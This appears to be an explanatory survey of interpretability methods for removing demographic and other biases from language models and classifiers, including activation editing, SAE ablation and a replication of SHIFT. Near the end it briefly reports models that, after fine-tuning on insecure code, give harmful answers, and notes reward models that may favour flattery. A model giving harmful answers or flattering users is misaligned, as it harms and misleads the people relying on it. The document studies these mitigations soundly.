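After the erasure, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess about which patients in the whole population have tubes. Among patients with the same diagnosis, though, the tube is easy to detect. A model that uses this activation as evidence of a collapsed lung will also underestimate how likely patients with tubes are to have one. If the model were predicting qualifications and the erased attribute were gender, the same erasure would cause it to rate equally qualified men and women differently.

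He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the task and the attribute are correlated. An eraser can then make the means equal both overall and within each task label only by destroying the linear signal for the task. They also apply LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. In all four models, an attribute that LEACE has erased remains detectable among images with the same task label. Their variant equalises the means within each label instead. It keeps the task signal, but anyone who knows the diagnosis can still guess who is likely to have a tube.

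### When the bias changes sign

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tried a similar edit on LLM judges, which often favour the longer of two answers. They found directions in each judge's residual stream that track length and projected them out. The length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, and they write that the projection "removes the bias".

The main text doesn't define the scale of this score. If zero means that length makes no difference, the judges now favour shorter answers, about a quarter as strongly as they originally favoured longer ones. After the projection, later layers receive nothing along the chosen directions, so those directions can't be causing the remaining bias. Length must then affect the verdict by another route, perhaps one that always favoured short answers but was too weak to show. On this reading, the negative score is evidence that the bias has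 not been removed.

But a score of zero may be the wrong goal. LLMBar, one of the benchmarks in the study, pairs good answers with worse ones that look better on the surface. Always picking the shorter answer on LLMBar would match the human labels 80% of the time. If the score is a correlation between length and verdict on questions like these, even a perfect judge would score below zero. An experimenter could distinguish a biased judge from an accurate one by padding one answer in pairs of equally good answers.

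The projection also didn't change how often the judges agreed with people, which counts against a large practical benefit. If length had been causing many of the judges' mistakes, removing its influence should have corrected some. However, the projection may have corrected some verdicts and made as many others wrong.

The study also covers position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Ablating the heads most responsible reduced this bias by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. When Mukherjee and Sitaram chose the heads on one benchmark and tested them on others, the reduction was 51%. This is good evidence that these heads account for part of the bias, but not all of it.

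Mukherjee and Sitaram don't claim to have shown which information the judges actually used.

### Hiring decisions under realistic conditions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) starts with a bias that prompting seemed to have removed already. Earlier studies had asked language models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the name. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model not to discriminate brought the gap in interview rates close to zero.

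Karvonen and Marks kept the anti-bias instructions and made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11%, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9%. These gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, then returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Where the models were biased, they consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. None of the written reasoning that Karvonen and Marks examined mentioned race or gender.

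So the anti-bias prompt had produced the first result on the list, and it didn't survive a paragraph about the employer.

They then edited the activations of four open models. The method is called affine concept editing, and for each layer it works as follows:

1. Average the activations over texts about each of two groups, such as Black and white people.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to a vector $u$ of length 1.
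3. Find the midpoint $b$ between the two averages along $u$.
4. While the model runs, move every activation to that midpoint, so that $h$ becomes $h - (u^\top h - b)\,u$.

If the groups average 5 and 1 along $u$, for example, every activation's component along $u$ is set to 3. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every token and every layer. Setting the component to zero instead badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, presumably because zero was far from its usual values.

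After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. The directions came from short synthetic texts, but they also worked on real résumés, for different companies and when the prompt said to be selective. This is much better evidence that the bias was removed than a lower score on the benchmark that supplied the directions. Karvonen and Marks contrast their result with that of Nguyen and Tan, who tried to erase race from two smaller models using DAS. Nguyen and Tan's edit roughly halved the bias and generalised poorly to other prompt templates.

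In their most interesting test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit reduced this bias too. A college also indicates prestige and region, but if the models had been responding only to those, directions learned from explicit signals of race would probably not have helped. The edit therefore seems to act on something the models infer from several cues.

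The edit still doesn't erase race, even for a linear probe. Suppose the group averages differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations of the two coordinates are 1 and 2. Dividing the difference by the standard deviations gives (1, 0.5), which points in a different direction from (1, 1). After we apply the published formula along that direction, the averages still differ by (−0.2, 0.4). By the LEACE condition, some linear classifier can then beat a constant guess. Karvonen and Marks say they want to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, not delete the concepts from the model.

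A gap of 2.5% would still mean 25 more interviews for every 1,000 applicants from the favoured group. The results are also averages over four anti-bias prompts, so gaps in opposite directions could partly cancel.

### Keeping the ability to recognise demographics

If a model has to use gender for some purposes and ignore it for others, a good edit would stop only the unwanted uses. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether this is possible in Gemma 2 9B. They asked the model to assign a gender or race to each name in a list, which it did with 87% accuracy for gender and 95% for race. They then asked for the same labels for a list of professions. Because a name is evidence of someone's gender but a profession like "engineer" shouldn't be, they treated any skew in the profession task as bias.

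For each task they picked 100 SAE latents per layer, either by attribution, which estimates how much a latent affects the model's answer, or by correlation, which measures how closely a latent's activity follows the demographic label. They set the chosen latents to zero and measured both tasks again. Zeroing the latents with the highest attribution for gender and names reduced gender bias by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. For race, the same method reduced bias by 34.2% and lowered accuracy by 2.1%.

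These percentages are changes in KL divergence from an even split. The change for race is substantial, but neither change is close to removal. If a model labels 90% of nurses as women, the divergence is 0.368. Reducing it by 6.1% gives 0.346, which corresponds to labelling 89% of them as women. For race, suppose the model gives one of the four labels to 85% of engineers and splits the rest evenly among the other three. Reducing the divergence by 34.2% lowers the 85% to about 74%.

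Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms for stereotypes and for recognition are independent. The gender result supports this only weakly. It shows that a small part of the bias can be removed without harming recognition, but the other 94% may depend on the same latents as recognition. For race, they themselves describe the two mechanisms as deeply entangled. Ablating the latents that correlate with race in the profession task lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% and hardly reduced the bias.

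When Shan and Mueller ablated only the latents that both methods had picked, race bias could rise by more than 95%. Choosing latents by attribution also failed on a task about the education each profession requires, where they compared the model's answers with US labour statistics. The ablated model answered "Bachelor's degree" for nearly every profession, and the bias score rose by 75.5%. Choosing latents by correlation lowered the score by about 31%, so a researcher who had tested only gender and race would have recommended the wrong method for education.

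In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) found an equally sharp trade-off in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They measured how far the gender balance of retrieved images departed from that of the whole collection, again as a KL divergence, and how well the model classified hair colour in the group where it did worst, as an AUC (0.5 is chance).

| Method | Gender imbalance (lower is better) | Worst-group AUC (higher is better) |
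| --- | --- | --- |
| no edit | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| zero the gender latents and rebuild the embedding | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| project out a gender direction built from the SAE's encoder | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| the same, adjusted to preserve performance | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Zeroing the latents nearly halved the imbalance but left the model barely able to tell hair colours apart in the worst-performing group. A lower imbalance alone doesn't show that the bias was removed, because a model that guesses at random also has no gender bias. When the latents were chosen in a more common way, zeroing them more than doubled the imbalance, to 0.260. The adjusted projection kept almost all of the performance but removed less than a third of the imbalance.

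### Checks for a claim of removal

No experiment can test every route by which an attribute might affect an output. A removal claim can still say which routes someone has tested and how large an effect the tests could have missed. If none of 1,000 independently sampled pairs changes its verdict, for example, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. The cases above suggest what to test:

- *New contexts.* Compute the edit on one set of prompts and measure the bias on prompts with different wording, employers and instructions. The anti-bias prompts failed here.
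- *Other expressions of the bias.* Change colleges, clubs and career breaks as well as names, and count the verdicts that flip in each direction instead of reporting only the net gap.
- *Other readers.* Train non-linear probes on new data, at several layers and token positions, and within each task label. If a probe succeeds, test by intervention whether the model uses the attribute.
- *Further fine-tuning.* Fine-tune the edited model on ordinary data that has nothing to do with the attribute, then measure the bias again.
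- *Lost abilities.* Test general knowledge, tasks that legitimately need the attribute, and accuracy in the worst group.
- *Other biases.* Measure race after editing gender, and the reverse. One of Shan and Mueller's edits reduced education and gender bias but increased race bias by 3%.

The fine-tuning check matters because an edit like that of Karvonen and Marks does not change the model's weights, so the bias returns when someone runs the model without the edit. Fine-tuning may also move the model's representation of race away from the direction computed earlier, and the edit would then miss part of it. Karvonen and Marks did not test the edit after fine-tuning, but they did test general knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Scores fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, but by 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B.

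### Methods that don't look inside

A researcher who edits a model's internals should also show that the edit does something a simpler method can't. The simplest alternative is to instruct the model to be fair, and Karvonen and Marks compared their edit with this. A stronger alternative is to change the attribute in the input and average the model's answers.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, develop this idea. A second model, the editor, rewrites each input once for every value of the attribute, and the final prediction is

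$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s\, M(\tau(x, s))$$

where $\tau(x, s)$ is the input rewritten with value $s$, $M$ is the original model's prediction and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a woman's biography a 30% chance of describing an attorney, and the same biography rewritten about a man 70%. With equal weights, the answer is 50% whichever version came first. If the editor is perfect, the second result on the list holds by construction.

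To test the method, Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six models to tell attorneys from paralegals, using data in which gender nearly always predicted the occupation. They then reversed the association in the test data. Without the method, the models had an average AUC of 0.271, far worse than chance, because they relied on gender. The method raised the average to 0.930 with automatically chosen weights and 0.913 with equal weights. Models trained on balanced data, in which gender did not predict occupation, reached 0.938. The method came close to this score, which suggests that the editor left few usable signs of gender in the text.

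These models had learned an unusually strong bias on purpose. Without the fine-tuning, the AUC rose only from 0.762 to 0.792.

With equal weights, the method needs only the model's predictions, so it would work on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot edit. It requires a rewrite and at least one extra run for every input. Someone must also name the attribute in advance, and the editor must find every trace of it. If the editor changes "Emily" to "Greg" but overlooks the women's college, both versions still mention the college and the average still reflects it.

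In the hiring experiments, averaging each candidate's score over both sets of names would have eliminated the gap on name-swapped résumés, while the internal edit guarantees only a gap of at most 2.5%. The case for the internal edit therefore depends on how well it handles cues that nobody thought to rewrite. The college test is the best evidence for it so far, but a fair comparison would test both methods on cues that appear in neither the editor's instructions nor the data used for the internal edit.

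## A worked case: removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) to remove biases that nobody has identified in advance. The paper's demonstration became a prominent example of bias removal with SAEs. A year later, critics got almost the same result by deleting pronouns, which requires already knowing that gender is the problem.

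### Nurses and professors

The demonstration used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies published by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues in 2019, which records each person's profession and gender. The task is to tell nurses from professors. In the training set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can get every example right by recognising profession, gender or both. The test set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so gender does not predict profession there.

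Most methods for correcting such a classifier need some labelled examples that separate gender from profession, such as biographies of male nurses, but SHIFT does not.

Marks and colleagues ran each biography through the small model Pythia-70M and averaged its activations after the second-to-last layer across all tokens. They then trained a linear classifier on these averages, without changing the language model.

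### SHIFT step by step

The latents came from 16 SAEs, one on the model's embeddings (the vectors it looks up for each token) and the others on later activations.

1. *Rank the latents.* The effect of a latent $a$ on biography $x$ is $m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x)$, where $m$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right profession. Marks and colleagues estimated this from gradients, summed it over the tokens and averaged it over biographies. They kept the 67 latents whose effects were above a cutoff.
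2. *Judge their relevance.* A person looked at the text that activated each latent most and at the tokens whose probabilities changed when it was ablated. One latent responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née", so it was irrelevant to the profession. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", so it was relevant. In total, they judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
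3. *Ablate the irrelevant ones.* They set these 55 latents to zero.
4. *Retrain, if necessary.* They trained the linear classifier again on the same biased biographies, with the 55 latents still at zero.

The last step looks risky because gender still predicts every training label. If the ablation had left an easily usable gender signal, the new classifier could have learned to rely on it.

### How much of the bias went away

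| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| biased | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| after SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| after SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The starting accuracy varies a little between accounts. The critics give it as 63%, and a later rerun got 59%.

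Agreement with gender is how often the classifier calls a man a professor or a woman a nurse. We can use it to work out how differently the classifier treats people who fit the training pattern and people who don't. Let $A$ be its average accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $C$ its average accuracy on the other two groups. Profession accuracy is $P = (A + C)/2$. When the classifier gets a male nurse wrong, it calls him a professor, which agrees with his gender, so agreement with gender is $G = (A + 1 - C)/2$. Rearranging gives

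$$A - C = 2G - 1$$

For the biased classifier, this gap is 74.8 points, with 99.3% accuracy on people who fit the pattern and 24.5% on the rest. SHIFT and retraining reduce the gap on this test to 4.0 points, a drop of about 95%. The classifier trained on balanced data has a gap of −1.2 points.

The choice of latents mattered, since ablating the same number of random latents left accuracy at 61.8%. Marks and colleagues also used the balanced data to find the 55 latents with the strongest effect on gender predictions. Ablating those gave the same profession accuracy as the human selection, but a lower worst-group accuracy of 62.9%. Applying the same procedure to neurons instead of latents gave only 75.5% accuracy, and 41.5% in the worst group. Marks and colleagues concluded that SHIFT "critically relies on the use of SAE features".

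A later repeat of the experiment used Gemma 2 2B. Ablation alone reduced the agreement between the classifier's predictions and gender from 81.9% to 51.5%, but accuracy in the worst group was still only 50.0%. Retraining raised that accuracy to 92.9%. Agreement with gender near 50% is therefore not enough to show that a classifier works.

### Ten latents do most of the work

In 2025, the critics split the 55 latents into 10 from the SAE on the embeddings and 45 from later in the model. They ablated each set separately, without retraining.

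| Latents ablated | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| all 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| the 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |

The ten embedding latents account for 89% of the improvement in accuracy and 93% of the improvement in worst-group accuracy. At the embedding, no attention head has moved information between tokens, so a latent there can respond to the word "she" but not to whether "she" refers to the subject of the biography or to a patient. Latents that recognise individual tokens therefore account for most of SHIFT's effect.

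The other 45 latents do nearly as well on average accuracy but almost 14 points worse on worst-group accuracy, so reporting only the average would have hidden most of the difference. These later latents don't necessarily represent anything more abstract than words. According to Marks and colleagues, many of the latents in the classifier's circuit detect gendered pronouns or names.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the accuracy part of this result in an appendix, with 86% for the embedding SAE alone and 88% for all 16 SAEs. The paper also reported 90% with a single SAE of a newer type at layer 4 and presented this as progress in SAE design. The critics took the embedding result as a sign that the task was too easy.

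### Deleting the words

To test this, the critics removed pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, then trained a linear classifier on the biased set without an SAE. With activations from layer 1, it reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group. SHIFT with retraining had reached 93.1% and 89.0%.

Deletion did worse at layer 4, the layer that Marks and colleagues used. Its accuracy there was 86.5%, 6.6 points below SHIFT with retraining. The critics have shown that a simple solution exists, but a developer who had only the biased data could not have known that layer 1 was better, because deletion at either layer would do well on biographies where gender predicts the profession.

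They also trained classifiers directly on the embeddings of another model. With gendered words deleted, a classifier trained on biased data got 92.7% of the balanced test set right. One trained on balanced data with those words left in got 89%, so differences of a few points on this task may not mean much.

A little algebra explains why embeddings are enough. If $e(t_i)$ is the embedding of the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, a linear classifier on their average computes

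$$b + w^\top\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(t_i)\right) = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w^\top e(t_i)$$

Each token has a fixed score, $w^\top e(t_i)$, and the classifier averages the scores. Suppose "nurse" scores +3, "he" scores −2, and every other word scores 0, with a positive average meaning "nurse" and a negative one meaning "professor". If a male nurse's biography contains "nurse" once and "he" three times, the scores total −3, so the average is negative and the classifier wrongly predicts "professor". Deleting every "he" raises the total to +3 and corrects the mistake, which requires neither a transformer nor any understanding of gender.

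### What the replication refutes

The replication refutes the argument that success on this task shows a need for SAEs. Marks and colleagues found that SHIFT with latents beat both SHIFT with neurons and a method based on keywords about the professions, but they did not compare it with deleting the gendered words. The same objection applies to *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which used SHIFT with SAEs specialised for rare concepts. Without retraining, worst-group accuracy was 88.5% with these SAEs, compared with 76.0% with the original ones. With retraining, the specialised SAEs reached 89.5%, about the same as deleting the words.

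The replication is consistent with the claim that SHIFT debiased the classifier on this test. The classifier treated the four groups much more equally after the ablation, and that holds whether the ablated latents represented gender or just the word "she". The critics write that they don't think their results show SHIFT to be a bad method. They argue that Bias in Bios, like any other simple dataset, is a poor test of it.

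The comparison also leaves out one advantage of SHIFT, which is that someone using it could discover the gender bias by reading the latents, whereas the critics knew about the bias before they chose which words to delete. But this task doesn't show that SAEs are needed to discover the bias either, because anyone who listed the highest-scoring words of a classifier trained on averaged embeddings would probably notice "she" near the top. SHIFT would have a clearer advantage with a bias that a short list of words wouldn't reveal.

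### The automated version in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned SHIFT into spurious correlation removal, one of the eight tests for comparing SAEs in *SAEBench*. A human can't read the latents of hundreds of SAEs, so they had to automate SHIFT's second step. In the 2024 version, a language model could judge whether each latent was related to gender or to a profession. It agreed moderately with human ratings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

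SAEBench uses a version of SHIFT that doesn't need a judge to choose which latents to remove. It trains a second linear classifier to predict gender, finds the latents that contribute most to that prediction, and sets them to zero in the biased classifier's input. This is fast and repeatable, but it needs gender labels, and someone has to name the bias first. So the test measures how well an SAE separates two known concepts and omits the part of SHIFT that finds an unknown one.

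The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. For the original 55 latents, the score would be $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$.

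Because the formula uses average accuracy, it can hide a failure in one group. The ten embedding latents would score 0.76 and the other 45 would score 0.71, which looks close. With worst-group accuracy in the same formula, the scores are 0.71 and 0.51.

SAEBench uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. In the reviews, the unwanted signal is whether the customer liked the product. For example, a classifier might be trained to tell books from CDs using only positive reviews of books and negative reviews of CDs. This is harder to fix by deleting words, because there are many more ways to express disappointment than to refer to someone as "she". But individual words are still strong clues to whether a review is positive, so removing this signal may not require a very abstract concept.

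The test also depends on what the classifier learns. In the 2024 version, Karvonen and colleagues found that their classifiers for Gemma 2 2B relied mostly on profession, so they removed *profession* to improve the prediction of gender. That is a reasonable way to compare SAEs, but it is not debiasing. Marks and colleagues had earlier found that their classifier for the same language model relied mostly on gender. Training settings may explain some of the difference, since the 2024 experiments showed that batch size and learning rate affect which signal a classifier relies on more.

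A method can also score better on this test and still be far from removing gender. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight SAEs for Pythia-70M and ablated the 20 latents most related to gender. For professors and nurses, their best method scored 0.066, compared with 0.047 for one large SAE, but this was still less than 7% of the possible improvement. For architects and journalists, the best score was 0.013. They suggest that one of their methods did badly because it produced more similar gender latents than the 20 they ablated.

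Karvonen and colleagues found a related problem in SAEBench. For most types of SAE, scores fell as the number of latents grew, perhaps because larger SAEs split one concept into many narrower ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow latents together, were the exception. The researchers also acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. Because SAEBench ranks SAEs only against each other, a high rank doesn't show that a developer should use an SAE instead of a simpler method.

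### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT retrains only a linear classifier. In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues extended the idea to the language model itself with concept-ablation fine-tuning. They identify directions for an unwanted concept and remove them from the activations while the model trains, so training can't reinforce the model's use of the concept along those directions. After training, the model runs without the ablation.

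One test of concept-ablation fine-tuning used models that learn to write insecure code and then start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method made such answers much rarer. This is a more demanding test than Bias in Bios, because there is no obvious list of words to delete from the code.

The critics call this work and SAEBench promising follow-ups with more complex data, but still consider the settings fairly artificial. They would like to see SHIFT applied to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model may score answers that flatter the user above correct ones, and flattery can take many forms. The critics also want comparisons with simpler methods, including deleting tokens.

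### Separating a concept from its words

To find out whether SHIFT removes the concept of gender or only gendered words, an experimenter needs biographies that reveal the person's gender without the words used to choose the latents. Suppose a biography of Sam contains one of these sentences:

- "Sam is Alex's brother, and Kim is Alex's sister."
- "Kim is Alex's brother, and Sam is Alex's sister."

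The two sentences contain the same words, but Sam is a man in the first and a woman in the second. A classifier that averages word scores must classify both sentences the same way, so one that classifies them differently must be using information about who is whose brother or sister.

The experiment would go as follows:

1. Train a classifier on male professors and female nurses. Half the biographies reveal gender through pronouns, and the other half only through a sentence like those above.
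2. Before editing anything, swap the two names in new biographies of the second kind and check that many verdicts change. If they don't, the classifier isn't using this cue, and there is nothing to remove. Pythia-70M may well be too small for this, so the experiment would probably need a larger model.
3. Choose the latents with SHIFT, using only the biographies with pronouns.
4. Ablate them without retraining, swap the names again, and count how many verdicts still change. Measure profession accuracy too.

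The test biographies contain no pronouns, so deleting pronouns can't affect the result, and ablating embedding latents that respond only to pronouns shouldn't either. If ablating latents in later layers makes the classifier's predictions stop changing while profession accuracy stays high, those latents carry information about the person's gender beyond the pronouns used to find them. If the predictions keep changing, the classifier still uses gender even though SHIFT has removed the effect of pronouns.
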